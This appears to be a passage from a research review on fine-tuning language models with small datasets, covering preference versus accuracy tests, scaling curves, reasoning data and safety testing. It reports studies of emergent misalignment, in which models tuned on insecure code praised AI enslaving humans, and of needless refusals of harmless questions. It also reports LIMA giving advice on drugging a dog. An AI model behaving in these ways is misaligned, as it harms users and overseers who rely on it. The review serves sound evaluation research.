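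Arena also continues to share conversations with developers who test unreleased models. Scale AI has stricter rules for Showdown. It lists only publicly available models, gives 30 days' notice before removing one, and doesn't give outsiders the preference data behind the ranking.

Zhou and colleagues faced a small version of the same problem when they picked LIMA from several checkpoints. But they used different prompts for the human comparison, so they couldn't have picked a checkpoint because it did well by chance in that comparison.

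## Testing accuracy and reasoning alongside preference

Correcting preference votes for style doesn't show whether either response is correct, because the voters may not have checked. To find out whether a small dataset makes a model accurate, researchers need questions with known answers. Several teams have run such tests on models that raters or LLM judges also compared, and the two kinds of results often conflict.

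### People's ratings of ChatGPT imitations

Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, fine-tuned base models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on ChatGPT's answers. They used conversations that users had posted online, including about 50,000 from the website ShareGPT, and trained on 0.3 million to 150 million tokens. The largest amount is 200 times the size of LIMA's dataset. They therefore tested imitation with a lot of data rather than small curated sets, but they measured both human preference and accuracy.

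For the preference test, 71 crowd workers compared the models' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts. Three people rated each pair, with the answers in random order and the systems' names hidden. They rated about 70% of the imitation answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better. Like LIMA's headline rates, this figure counts ties as successes, so the imitation models won more often than they lost only if raters called ties on fewer than 40% of prompts. The result was still impressive for such small models, and Gudibande and colleagues were surprised by how good the answers looked.

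The results on the accuracy tests were very different. The team used MMLU; HumanEval, a set of programming tasks; and Natural Questions, a set of questions about facts that appear in Wikipedia. Training on the broad collection of ChatGPT conversations didn't improve the models on any of them. More of the same data left the scores flat or lowered them, but larger base models scored higher.

The results on Natural Questions also include models trained on a narrower dataset, made up of 6,000 short factual questions and answers that ChatGPT had generated in the style of the test:

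| Base model | No fine-tuning | Broad ChatGPT conversations | Short factual questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 17 | 10 | 22 |
| LLaMA 13B | 20 | 15 | 27 |

ChatGPT scored 31. Training on conversations made both models worse, while the narrower set took the larger one most of the way to ChatGPT.

Some of this difference probably comes from format, which can affect benchmark scores as well as raters' preferences. Natural Questions counts an answer only if it matches the reference exactly, so a model that has learned to chat may lose credit for putting the right name in a sentence. Gudibande and colleagues suspect that conversational training conflicts with the benchmarks in this way. The 6,000 short answers may have helped by teaching the model the expected format, since they can't have contained most of the facts in the test.

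Format is less likely to explain the lack of progress in programming, because a program checks whether the code works. The crowd workers never saw this weakness, because the researchers had removed coding prompts that the workers couldn't reliably judge.

The imitation models closely matched ChatGPT's style. GPT-4 classified 57% of the base model's outputs as authoritative in tone. After training on 20 million tokens, the share rose to 99%, compared with 98% for ChatGPT. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the base model also used one 13% of the time, and the model trained on 150 million tokens did so 81% of the time. In one example, a user asks how one machine-learning algorithm improves on another. The imitation model's answer has the same structure as ChatGPT's, with an overview, a list of differences and a closing summary, but it describes the differences incorrectly.

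The study shows that a rating close to ChatGPT's is poor evidence of similar abilities. It doesn't establish how many of the answers people liked were wrong, because the benchmarks used different questions from the 255 prompts. People may have been right that an imitation model's holiday plan was as good as ChatGPT's, even though the same model did worse on factual questions.

Gudibande and colleagues nevertheless agree with much of the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis. Their results challenge the use of preference ratings as evidence that a fine-tuned model has caught up with a stronger one.

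### LIMA's examples on a benchmark suite

In *LIMIT*, Jha, Havens and colleagues (2023) tested LIMA's own dataset in a similar way. They fine-tuned MPT-7B and MPT-30B, two open base models from MosaicML, on LIMA's 1,000 single-turn examples. For comparison, they trained the same base models on MosaicML's instruction datasets, which have 59,300 examples for the smaller model and 56,200 for the larger. These datasets mostly contain short answers to benchmark-style questions.

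The team measured accuracy on 34 benchmarks, including MMLU, and corrected the scores for guessing. For example, a model that gets 30% on questions with four options gets a corrected score of (0.30 − 0.25)/(1 − 0.25), or about 0.07. To measure preference, the team had GPT-4 compare the models' answers to each of LIMA's 300 test prompts and did not allow ties.

Training on LIMA's examples improved both base models' benchmark scores, but training on the instruction datasets improved them more. The 7-billion-parameter model trained on LIMA's data scored lower than the one trained on an instruction dataset in world knowledge, symbolic problems and reading comprehension. The larger LIMA-trained model scored lower mainly in reading comprehension, which the instruction dataset used for comparison at that size covers heavily.

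GPT-4 chose the model trained on LIMA's data over the one trained on the full instruction dataset 60.7% of the time at 30 billion parameters, but only 54.7% of the time at 7 billion, which is close to an even split for 300 prompts. Jha and colleagues noticed that the LIMA-trained models wrote longer answers with more bullet points. They didn't analyse how length affected the verdicts, so style may explain much of GPT-4's preference.

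The number of examples mattered less than their type. A random 5,000 examples from the instruction dataset gave MPT-7B about the same benchmark scores as all 59,300, and 1,000 were enough for MPT-30B. The researchers then combined these small subsets with LIMA's thousand:

| Model | Training data | Benchmarks | GPT-4's preference over training on LIMA alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| MPT-7B | 5,000 instruction examples | Like the full set | 40.9% |
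| MPT-7B | LIMA plus the same 5,000 | Close to the full set | 65.1% |
| MPT-30B | 1,000 instruction examples | Like the full set | 20.5% |
| MPT-30B | LIMA plus the same 1,000 | Close to the full set | 46.7% |

Mixing the two kinds of example recovered nearly all of the benchmark performance without much loss of preference. For the smaller model, the mixture even beat LIMA's data alone, possibly because 1,000 examples were too few for a model of that size, as LIMA's footnote about the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA suggests.

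These results support using small datasets, but only when the examples cover what the test measures. LIMA's data didn't necessarily make the models less knowledgeable, because a model trained on multi-paragraph advice may know an answer and still do worse on a test that expects a single phrase. Jha and colleagues trained each model only once per dataset, so they couldn't estimate how much the scores would vary between runs.

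### A judge that preferred wrong answers

In both studies, the main accuracy tests used different questions from the preference comparison. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* describes an experiment that used the same questions for both. The researchers fine-tuned one copy of Llama 3 8B, a newer base model from Meta, on LIMA's 1,000 examples, another on 1,000 school mathematics problems from the GSM8K dataset, and a third on about 1,000 multihop questions, which require linking two facts. For example, the model must name the government post held by a woman whom the question identifies only by a film role.

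GPT-4o then compared the answers of the LIMA-trained model with those of each specialist, using the instructions from LIMA's own evaluation.

| Test | Accuracy, LIMA-trained | Accuracy, specialist | GPT-4o preferred LIMA-trained | GPT-4o preferred specialist | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 14.7% | 46.5% | 84.4% | 0.24% | 14.2% |
| Multihop questions | 21% | 36% | 20% | 57% | 23% |

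In mathematics, GPT-4o overwhelmingly preferred the model that was right about a third as often. On multihop questions, its preference agreed with accuracy.

GPT-4o chose a wrong answer over a right one on at least 16.2% of the mathematics problems, or about one in six, and the true share could be much higher. The specialist was right on 46.5% of the problems and the LIMA-trained model on 14.7%, so the specialist alone was right on at least 31.8%. GPT-4o chose the LIMA-trained model's answer on all but 15.6% of the problems. Even if the specialist alone was right on all of that 15.6%, there remain another 16.2% on which GPT-4o chose the wrong answer over the specialist's right one.

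The estimate assumes that the scoring program recognised correct answers in the LIMA-trained model's freer style. If it missed some because of their format, the accuracy gap is smaller than it looks. The three preference shares also add up to 98.8%, so one of them may be slightly wrong. Neither problem is likely to explain a preference as lopsided as 84.4% to 0.24%.

Style may explain why the two tests differ. The mathematics specialist learned to write sub-questions, with asterisks before each answer and hash marks before the final number, which looks odd to anyone expecting a chat assistant. The multihop specialist sounded more like an assistant because it learned to write "Let's answer this step-by-step" and to finish with a sentence giving the final answer. The tests may also differ because GPT-4o could spot a wrong name more easily than an arithmetic error. The multihop test also has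 only 100 questions, so its percentages are less precise.

People might have judged the answers differently from GPT-4o. LLM judges often favour formatting more than people do, so human raters might have minded the asterisks less and preferred the correct answers. But crowd workers can also be more lenient than GPT-4 towards errors, as in Wu and Aji's experiment. Human raters would probably prefer the specialist more often than GPT-4o did if they worked through each problem, but they might not if they skimmed.

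A team could answer this by showing raters a sample of the same pairs and giving half of the raters the correct answers. It should then report preferences separately for pairs where both responses are right, only one is right, or both are wrong. Preferring the wrong response when only one is right is a clear failure of judgment. An overall win rate combines such failures with reasonable preferences, such as choosing the clearer explanation when both responses are right.

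### How accuracy grows with more examples

*Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* also measures how quickly accuracy improves as the dataset grows. The researchers fine-tuned several Llama and Mistral base models on sets from 100 examples up to as many as 10,000, depending on the task. They fitted the results with a power law:

P = a × D^(1/b)

The curve is P = aD^(1/b), where P is the score in percent, D is the number of training examples, and a and b are constants for each model and task. Multiplying D by ten multiplies P by 10^(1/b), so extra data helps less when b is larger. For Llama 3 8B in mathematics, a is 19.47 and b is 7.66. With 1,000 examples, the curve gives 19.47 × 1,000^(1/7.66), or about 48%, which is close to the specialist's 46.5%.

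| Task for Llama 3 8B | b | Curve at 100 examples | Curve at 1,000 examples | Effect of ten times the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 7.66 | 36% | 48% | × 1.35 |
| Multihop questions | 7.77 | 21% | 28% | × 1.34 |
| Following instructions (Conifer data) | 11.90 | 46% | 56% | × 1.21 |
| Following instructions (Dolly data) | 21.12 | 38% | 43% | × 1.12 |
| Coding | 23.43 | 33% | 36% | × 1.10 |

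In mathematics, extra examples keep helping well beyond the first thousand, but in coding they add so little that a team with a small budget could reasonably stop early. The two instruction-following datasets, Conifer and Dolly, produce different curves on the same test. Conifer's prompts contain many explicit constraints, as the test prompts do, whereas Dolly's are everyday requests. A plateau can therefore mean that the model has learned what it can from one kind of example, even though better-chosen examples would still help.

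The curves are only approximate. The multihop curve gives 28% for 1,000 examples, but the specialist scored 36%. Curves of this form also cannot hold as datasets keep growing. The one for mathematics, for example, would pass 100% at about 280,000 examples.

To find out what improved, the researchers had GPT-4o check the wrong answers from the base model and from models trained on 100 examples, 1,000 examples and the full set. It checked each answer separately for format errors and reasoning errors, and for calculation errors in mathematics. From these counts, the researchers concluded that format levels off at about 100 examples while reasoning keeps improving. Someone reading a few answers from the 100-example model would see neat sub-questions in the right order and could easily conclude that the model had learned the task.

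The paper also relates the number of wrong answers to the number of errors of each kind. For Llama 3 8B in mathematics, a straight line explained 98% of the variation for reasoning errors (r² = 0.98) and 93% for format errors (r² = 0.93). This evidence is weak because it compares just four versions of the model, and both kinds of error decline with training. The plateau at 100 examples is more convincing.

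Another experiment helps separate the effect of a chat style from the effect of practice in reasoning. The researchers collected 100 news events that happened after Llama 3 8B's pretraining data ended and wrote a multihop question about each. They included the relevant event in the prompt, so the model only had to use it. The base model answered 34% of the questions correctly, compared with 48% after training on LIMA's examples and 71% after training on multihop questions about older events. Practice in multihop reasoning therefore helped considerably more than learning to behave like an assistant, though some of the extra gain may come from having practised the test's exact answer format.

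### The hypothesis as a claim about program length

The power-law results refute the idea that a few examples bring a model to its best possible performance. Whether they refute the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis depends on how the hypothesis is defined. Vergara-Browne and colleagues replied in an ICML 2026 paper by defining it in measurable terms.

They define a task T by its possible inputs and outputs, how often each input occurs, and a rule for scoring answers. In school mathematics, for example, an answer scores 1 if it is correct and 0 otherwise. The complexity of the task at a target score δ is the length of the shortest program P that reaches this score:

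C(T_δ) = min { length(P) : score of P on T ≥ δ }

A program that solves 90% of school mathematics problems from scratch would presumably be very long, because it has to understand English, plan the steps and do the arithmetic. Now suppose that the program may also use a pretrained model with parameters θ, and that those parameters don't count towards its length:

C(T_δ | θ) = min { length(P) : score of P on T, using θ, ≥ δ }

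The amount of information a model contains about a task is the difference in length between the program needed without the model and the program needed with it. In these terms, the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis is the claim that many useful tasks need only a short program with a pretrained model, but a long one without it.

This definition makes different kinds of adaptation comparable. A program can contain a prompt with a few examples, a set of training examples together with code to fine-tune the model on them, or new parameters to add to the model. Vergara-Browne and colleagues measure the size of all of these in bits, excluding standard software libraries. They use the model itself to compress any text, so text that the model predicts well adds few bits. A token with a probability of ½ takes one bit, and a token with a probability of ¼ takes two. The number of bits is the same negative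 log-probability that SFT uses as its loss, with logarithms to base 2.

If the base model needed two bits per token, LIMA's thousand long examples, with 750,000 tokens in total, would take about 190 kilobytes, which is a fairly short program under this definition.

The experiments tested SmolLM3 3B and two sizes of Olmo 3 on school mathematics, English-to-French translation, and instruction following. Without adaptation, the pretrained models solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of the mathematics problems. A program of 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes, raised the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 to 72.2%. The skills of school mathematics cannot fit into 545 bytes, most of which are ordinary code for running the model, so they must already have been in the model's parameters.

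A 151-kilobyte program raised the same model's score to 78.4%, and much larger programs did not raise it substantially further. The reply to *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* is therefore that a small amount of information can bring a model to a high score, even if reaching the highest possible score takes far more.

Other results show that the programs may need to be much longer. The pretrained 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 reached its best mathematics score with a program of about 600 kilobytes and its best instruction-following score with one of about 3 megabytes. SmolLM3's mathematics score levelled off only at around 6.2 gigabytes. The model's 3 billion parameters take up 6 gigabytes at 16 bits each, so the program was in effect a complete set of new parameters.

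After the developers' full post-training, programs longer than about 1.25 kilobytes made little further difference. Vergara-Browne and colleagues conclude that pretraining makes strong performance possible and that post-training makes it much easier to reach. However, the developers' post-training included training data for both the mathematics and instruction-following tests, which could account for part of the drop. The best mathematics score the researchers found for SmolLM3 also rose from 58.4% to 82.8%, so post-training appears to have raised the achievable score as well as making strong performance easier to reach.

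Nobody can compute the length of the shortest possible program, so every measured length is an upper limit. This makes the evidence for short programs stronger than the evidence for long ones. The 151-kilobyte program works, and a better method could only shorten it, but the 6.2-gigabyte figure may just mean that the team's methods found nothing shorter.

The reply settles part of the dispute. It provides good evidence that a little information is enough for a high score on the tasks tested, and it shows that this is a separate claim from saying a little information is enough for the best score. The power-law results are evidence against only the latter claim, so both sets of findings can be true.

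It leaves open which of the two claims Zhou and colleagues meant, although their corollary is only that a small set of examples is sufficient, which is closer to the first. Vergara-Browne and colleagues also deliberately set no threshold for a "short" program or a "high" score, so two people could agree on every measurement and still disagree about whether adaptation is superficial. Because none of their tasks measures whether people like an answer, the results can't show whether LIMA's preference rates reflect useful answers or an attractive style.

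### Small datasets for reasoning

If a model already has the skills, about a thousand examples might also be enough for much harder problems. Two papers from early 2025 tested this using only supervised fine-tuning on long worked solutions, in which the model checks and corrects its steps before answering. Both measured how often the answers were correct, so raters' preferences couldn't affect the main results.

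In *LIMO* ("Less Is More for Reasoning"), Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained a model on 817 mathematics problems. They started with tens of millions of problems and kept only those that even strong reasoning models often failed. Candidate solutions came from people and from several models, including DeepSeek-R1, a leading open reasoning model at the time. They removed solutions with wrong answers, then selected those with clear steps and frequent checks.

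In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a language model on 1,000 questions, mostly in mathematics and science. They chose the questions from a pool of 59,029 for quality, difficulty and variety, and took all the solutions from Google's Gemini Flash Thinking model. Training took 26 minutes on 16 processors.

The paper also introduced "budget forcing", which controls how long the model works on a problem. When the model is about to end its reasoning, the software prevents it from stopping and adds the word "Wait", which often leads the model to recheck its work. The software can also cut the reasoning short and make the model answer.

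| | LIMO | s1-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct |
| AIME 2024, a school mathematics competition | 16.5% → 57.1% | 26.7% → 50.0% (56.7% with budget forcing) |
| MATH500, competition problems | 79.4% → 94.8% | 84.0% → 92.6% (93.0%) |
| GPQA, advanced science questions | 48.0% → 66.7% | 49.0% → 56.6% (59.6%) |

The gains are much too large for presentation to explain. LIMO also improved on Chinese mathematics exams, although its training set had no problems in Chinese. Its score on the 2024 Chinese high-school league competition, for example, rose from 27.3% to 75.4%.

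The AIME scores are less precise than they look, partly because the test has only 30 problems. Each is worth 3.3 percentage points, and with budget forcing, s1-32B solved only two more. The two teams also report different scores for the same starting model, 16.5% and 26.7%. One reason may be that Ye and colleagues averaged 16 attempts at each problem, while Muennighoff and colleagues made one attempt, choosing the most probable token at each step.

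Both teams explain their results much as Zhou and colleagues explained LIMA's. They say the model has seen a great deal of mathematics in pretraining, and a few good solutions teach it to use that knowledge at length. The s1 data supports this, because a grader judged only 53.6% of its solutions to be correct. So many errors should have done serious damage if the model had mainly been learning mathematical facts. It seems to have learned how to work through a problem, such as by trying an approach, checking it and starting again.

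The result depended on the starting model. When Ye and colleagues trained the older Qwen1.5-32B-Chat on the same LIMO data, it reached only 10.0% on AIME and 60.4% on MATH500. The older model has the same architecture and size as the newer one, but its pretraining included less high-quality mathematics and code. The two models' later training may also have differed, so the comparison doesn't completely isolate the effect of pretraining.

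Both teams started from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which, unlike the base model used for LIMA, had already gone through post-training to follow instructions. The 817 examples were therefore the last step of a much larger process. The solutions also came largely from reasoning models that were expensive to build. DeepSeek-R1, for instance, needed large-scale reinforcement learning. The small datasets let other teams reproduce some of these models' ability cheaply, but they don't show that a thousand examples could have produced it without such a teacher.

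The examples are also long. Ye and colleagues allowed up to 16,384 tokens each, eight times the limit in LIMA's training, so the dataset again contains more text than one would expect from the number of examples.

Whether more data would help is less certain. Muennighoff and colleagues trained the same model on all 59,000 of their examples and got 53.3% on AIME, against 50.0% for the selected thousand. The 95% interval for the difference runs from −13 to +20 points, so the larger set could be a lot better or somewhat worse. On MATH500, where the estimate is more precise, the scores were almost equal. But a DeepSeek model trained with SFT alone on 800,000 examples reached 72.6% on AIME. It had a different teacher, so the extra data may not fully explain its higher score. Muennighoff and colleagues leave open whether a thousand examples could match it.

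Selection clearly mattered in one of their tests. Training on a thousand examples chosen only for variety gave 26.7% on AIME, no better than the starting model, and the interval for the difference from the selected set is entirely below zero. A random thousand gave 36.7%. On MATH500, though, the models trained on thousand-example sets all scored between 90.4% and 93.0%, so the benefit of careful selection showed mostly on the hardest problems. Ye and colleagues likewise found that replacing easy problems with former AIME problems raised the AIME score by 16 points, with 500 examples in each case.

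*Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), a review of reasoning methods, reports that the s1 team later replaced Gemini's solutions with DeepSeek-R1's to train the s1.1 models. The grader judged only 63.0% of the new solutions correct.

Jin, Yang and colleagues (2026) note in *Reasoning Quality Emerges Early* that choosing fine-tuning examples is usually expensive because it relies on strong reasoning models. They instead identify difficult problems from a model's loss on the first 100 tokens of each solution. In tests with Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B on mathematics and medical questions, their selections beat those of earlier methods by at most 1.7% and used 91% fewer tokens. The main benefit was therefore the saving in tokens. The small gain in accuracy suggests that several reasonable selection rules work about equally well for models of this size.

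*CHIMERA* (2026) tested a compact set of machine-generated problems on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that had already learned to reason at length. Training on them raised the model's AIME 2024 score by 5.3 points and its GPQA score by 4.3. Training the same model on any of three existing reasoning datasets, OpenThoughts-114K, DeepMath-103K or OpenScience, made it worse overall. In the LIMO experiments, however, OpenThoughts-114K had raised Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct from 16.5% to 50.2% on AIME. The same dataset can thus greatly improve a model that hasn't yet learned to reason at length but worsen one that has.

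## Testing safety and consistency

Preference rates and accuracy scores are averages, so a model can score well on both and still occasionally give an answer that gets someone hurt. A safety claim therefore needs a separate test.

### What an average hides

Suppose raters compare models A and B separately with the same opponent on 300 prompts. Each model wins 135 comparisons, ties 60 and loses 105, so both have an equivalent-or-preferred rate of 65%. A's losing answers are just dull or muddled, but three of B's would seriously harm anyone who followed them, for example by recommending ten times the safe dose of a medicine.

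On a form like LIMA's, a rater marks both the dull answer and the dangerous one as losses. If B's developers fixed all three harmful answers, its rate would rise to 66% at most, and the margin of error is over 5 points. Raters might not have marked all three as losses, because crowd workers often miss errors in confident answers.

B gives a harmful answer to one in a hundred prompts. Someone who sends it 100 prompts has a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of getting at least one harmful answer. A service that used B to answer a million prompts a day would give about 10,000 harmful answers a day.

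### LIMA's thirty sensitive prompts

Zhou and colleagues tested safety separately, though on a small scale. Thirteen of LIMA's thousand training examples refuse all or part of a request and explain why. Of the 300 test prompts, 30 were potentially sensitive, and LIMA answered 24 of these (80%) safely. That included six of the ten prompts with malicious intent and 18 of the other 20.

LIMA was more likely to fail when the malicious intent was implicit, although the paper doesn't count these cases separately. It refused to provide a celebrity's address, but when a user asked what to slip into a neighbour's dog's food to stop it barking at night, it recommended a drug and explained how to give it. The request resembles an ordinary question about pets, and 13 examples can't cover many such cases.

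The simple margin of error for preference rates is unreliable with so few prompts. Wilson's interval works better. For an observed share p of n prompts, with z = 1.96, it is

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

LIMA gave safe answers to 24 of 30 prompts, so the 95% confidence interval for its rate of safe answers is 62.7% to 90.5%. It answered six of the ten malicious prompts safely, which gives an interval of 31.3% to 83.2%. Its true failure rate on malicious prompts could therefore be from about one in six to two in three.

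### How many prompts a safety claim needs

Suppose a model passes all n trials of a safety test. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of a perfect score is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest failure rate that the test leaves open at 95% confidence:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from −ln 0.05, which is 2.996.

| Trials without a failure | Failure rate still possible |
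|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

Even a perfect score on LIMA's 30 prompts would have been consistent with a failure rate of nearly one in ten. To claim fewer than one failure in a thousand, a team needs about 3,000 trials with no failures, or about 4,700 with one.

The grader also has to recognise unsafe answers. If it catches only 90% of them and flags none in a test of n answers, the true rate of unsafe answers could still be as high as about 3.3/n, at 95% confidence.

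This calculation is valid only if the trials are independent and the questions resemble those users will ask. Asking the same 30 questions 100 times each gives 3,000 answers but does not show how the model would answer other questions.

Zhou and colleagues concede that LIMA is vulnerable to both unlucky samples and adversarial prompts. Repeating ordinary prompts will reveal unlucky samples, but it doesn't test how the model handles attackers, who choose their prompts and can keep trying. If the model fails on 0.1% of attempts, 1,000 attempts have a 63% chance of producing at least one failure, and an attacker who learns from each attempt may need far fewer.

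### Who writes the safety prompts

Nardo, whose post also criticised LIMA's headline rates, objected that the LIMA team had chosen most of the test prompts itself. Nardo compared this to Schneier's law, a saying from computer security that anyone can design a code they can't break themselves. Researchers may fail to make their own model misbehave because it is safe, or because they aren't good at finding its weaknesses.

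LIMA gave unsafe answers to six of its developers' own 30 prompts, so the prompts were good enough to find failures. This weakens the objection to developers writing their own test. But a more skilled or persistent tester would probably have found more failures, so the 80% rate of safe answers may be too optimistic for users who are looking for weaknesses.

Nardo also complained that the researchers hadn't given the other models the same safety test. This is the better criticism, because nobody can tell whether 80% is good or bad without knowing how Claude or Alpaca 65B did on the same prompts. The comparison would have taken little extra work. The 30 prompts were part of the 300-prompt test set, so the team already had five other assistants' answers to them and only had to grade those 150 answers for safety. Alpaca's answers would have been the most informative, since it has the same base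 model as LIMA.

Nardo then argued that the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis is probably false, because simple fine-tuning can't ensure that a model never gives illegal, abusive or deceptive answers. A commenter replied that the hypothesis isn't about ruling out bad answers, and the wording of the hypothesis supports this.

Nardo answered that Zhou and colleagues claim in the corollary that a small set of examples can "sufficiently" tune a model, but never define "sufficiently". If 80% safe answers are sufficient, LIMA supports the corollary, but few companies would release a public assistant with that safety rate. Much of this dispute comes from the two senses of "align", since a thousand examples might be enough to make an assistant helpful but too few to make it safe.

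### How many safety examples help

The LIMA paper doesn't vary the number of refusals, so it can't show whether 13 was too few. In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned LLaMA 7B on 20,000 Alpaca examples and varied the number of added safety examples from 100 to 2,000. Each safety example paired a harmful request with a safe response by GPT-3.5, usually a refusal.

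Without any safety examples, 44 of the first 50 answers to malicious instructions were unsafe. Harmfulness began to fall with 100 safety examples, and 500 to 1,000 reduced it substantially. Scores on general benchmarks hardly changed. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the model scored 77.16% with no safety examples and 77.09% with 2,000.

The safety examples also caused needless refusals. Bianchi and colleagues asked 50 harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill weeds. The model trained with 2,000 safety examples responded to more than half of them as if they were dangerous. This model would have seemed one of the best if only harmful answers had been measured.

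LIMA's 13 refusals are far fewer than the smallest number in this experiment, but they make up 1.3% of its dataset, compared with 0.5% for 100 examples among 20,000. Nobody has shown whether the number or the share matters more. Bianchi and colleagues tested only direct requests and expected skilled attackers to get around the training.

The wording of the refusals may matter as much as their number. *Refuse without Refusal* (Kim and Kim, 2026) splits each safety response into a stock refusal and the reason for it. The stock refusals led models to rely on superficial cues and confuse questions about shooting a photo with questions about shooting a person. Training on the reasons alone reduced false refusals and kept safety at a comparable level. LIMA's refusals also give reasons, which may have helped, but its paper has no test for false refusals.

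In *STAR-1*, Wang, Tu and colleagues (2025) tested whether a thousand examples could make reasoning models safe. They started with about 530,000 harmful requests from 18 sources and removed duplicates, which left about 41,000. DeepSeek-R1 answered each one by reasoning through a written safety policy. The team kept the 2,368 responses that GPT-4o gave full marks and selected a varied set of 1,000 from them.

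They fine-tuned five models that had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's outputs. The safety scores below are averages over four benchmarks with 1,033 prompts in total, and the reasoning scores are averages over five.

| Starting model | Safe answers | Reasoning score |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | 35.8% → 90.3% | 44.2 → 43.0 |
| Qwen 7B | 45.4% → 93.3% | 60.4 → 57.4 |
| Llama 8B | 55.7% → 94.6% | 56.3 → 55.2 |
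| Qwen 14B | 64.5% → 95.6% | 70.2 → 68.8 |
| Qwen 32B | 68.4% → 96.1% | 74.8 → 76.1 |

The gains were large, and the choice of examples clearly mattered. On the two smallest models, training on SafeChain, an older set of 40,000 safety examples, gave an average of 71%, about 21 points lower than training on STAR-1's 1,000 examples.

The 32-billion-parameter model's percentages still imply about 48 unsafe answers to the 1,033 prompts. It gave none on one benchmark of 313 prompts, but by the 3/n rule its true failure rate there could be as high as about 1%. Wang, Tu and colleagues had each model always choose its most probable token, so their test couldn't show whether random sampling would sometimes produce unsafe answers.

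STAR-1 also caused needless refusals. Two of the models answered only 68.9% of borderline but harmless questions properly. Adding up to 915 harmless examples that looked like harmful ones raised this to 78.1%, while the share of safe answers fell from 94.0% to 90.3%. These results support using a small safety dataset, but it should include requests the model should answer as well as ones it should refuse.

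### When a small dataset makes behaviour worse

Fine-tuning can also make a model less safe, even when none of the examples is about safety. Betley, Warncke and colleagues first reported this effect in February 2025 and describe it in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (2026). They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which the assistant wrote code with security flaws and didn't mention them. They then asked the model questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world.

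On eight selected questions, 20% of the fine-tuned model's answers were misaligned. These included malicious advice and claims that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers. Betley and colleagues call this emergent misalignment.

Models trained on secure code didn't behave this way. Neither did models trained on the same flawed code when the user had asked for it, for example to teach a security class, so the flawed code alone can't explain the effect. Betley and colleagues suggest that the model learns something about the assistant's intentions, since an assistant that hides flaws from a trusting user appears malicious.

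In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI found the same effect when they trained models on incorrect advice about health, law, car maintenance and several other subjects. Correct advice on the same subjects didn't cause it. When training on insecure code had made a model misaligned, further training on about 200 harmless examples fully suppressed the misalignment.

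Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, reproduced the result with GPT-4o but found it less general than it first appeared. They trained 12 open models twice each, with different random seeds. Only two, both with more than 200 billion parameters, became significantly misaligned both times, and three others did so once. They also point out that the researchers in the original study chose its eight questions for their interesting answers. On 48 questions fixed in advance, the misalignment rate was 6%, compared with 20% on the original eight.

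Two other papers suggest that the effect isn't limited to one model or dataset. In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026), all four models tested, two from OpenAI and two from the Qwen family, had lower alignment scores after training on insecure code. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) lists 49 dataset files from studies of emergent misalignment, 41 of which reportedly cause the effect. Because the files come from those studies, the list doesn't show how often an ordinary narrow dataset would cause it.

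Most of these datasets are several times larger than LIMA's. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* uses only sets with at least 4,000 examples, so that a weak result is less likely to come from a lack of data. But *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports harmful behaviour on unrelated subjects after training on sets of 1,089 to 1,247 harmful examples.

The amount of training matters as well as the number of examples. In Schreiber and Goldstein's study, the largest model had learned at least 93% of the coding task after 8 of 40 training steps, or about 1,000 examples, and wasn't yet significantly misaligned. They conclude that stopping early usually prevents misalignment with little loss in coding performance. Betley and colleagues are more doubtful, because a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model kept improving at the coding task after misalignment had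 begun to appear, though both conclusions may be right for the models tested.

There is little reason to think LIMA's data had this effect. Its examples are varied and mostly good, and Betley and colleagues cite a finding that misalignment appeared only when at least 75% of the training examples were insecure code, so a few bad forum answers among a thousand are unlikely to cause it. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues also found that incorrect answers written by people caused broad misalignment only in models that were already slightly misaligned or had become slightly incoherent.

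These experiments partly support the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis. A few hundred harmless examples can't teach a model good behaviour from scratch, so they presumably bring back behaviour that it had already learned. But a helpful assistant and a malicious one differ in much more than format. A small dataset can therefore greatly improve or harm safety, and its developers should test for these effects even if their examples are only about code or cooking.

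### A consistency test

A consistency test checks whether a model stays safe when the same request comes again, in other words, or in the middle of a conversation. The simplest part is to send each prompt several times at the settings that users will have. Let sᵢⱼ be 1 if the model's jth answer to prompt i is safe and 0 if it isn't. For n prompts with k answers each,

mean = (1/nk) Σᵢ Σⱼ sᵢⱼ

worst case = (1/n) Σᵢ minⱼ sᵢⱼ

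The worst-case score is the share of prompts on which every answer was safe. Suppose model C always fails on the same fifth of the prompts, while model D has a 20% chance of failing each time it answers any prompt. Both average about 80% safe answers, the same as LIMA's score.

| Answers per prompt | Worst case, model C | Worst case, model D |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% |
| 5 | 80% | 33% |
| 10 | 80% | 11% |

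LIMA's result fits either pattern because it is based on only one answer per prompt. The difference matters to developers because they can look for what C's failures have in common and add training examples of that kind, but D has no particular weakness to fix. The worst-case score can only fall as the number of attempts, k, grows, so a fair comparison uses the same k for every model.

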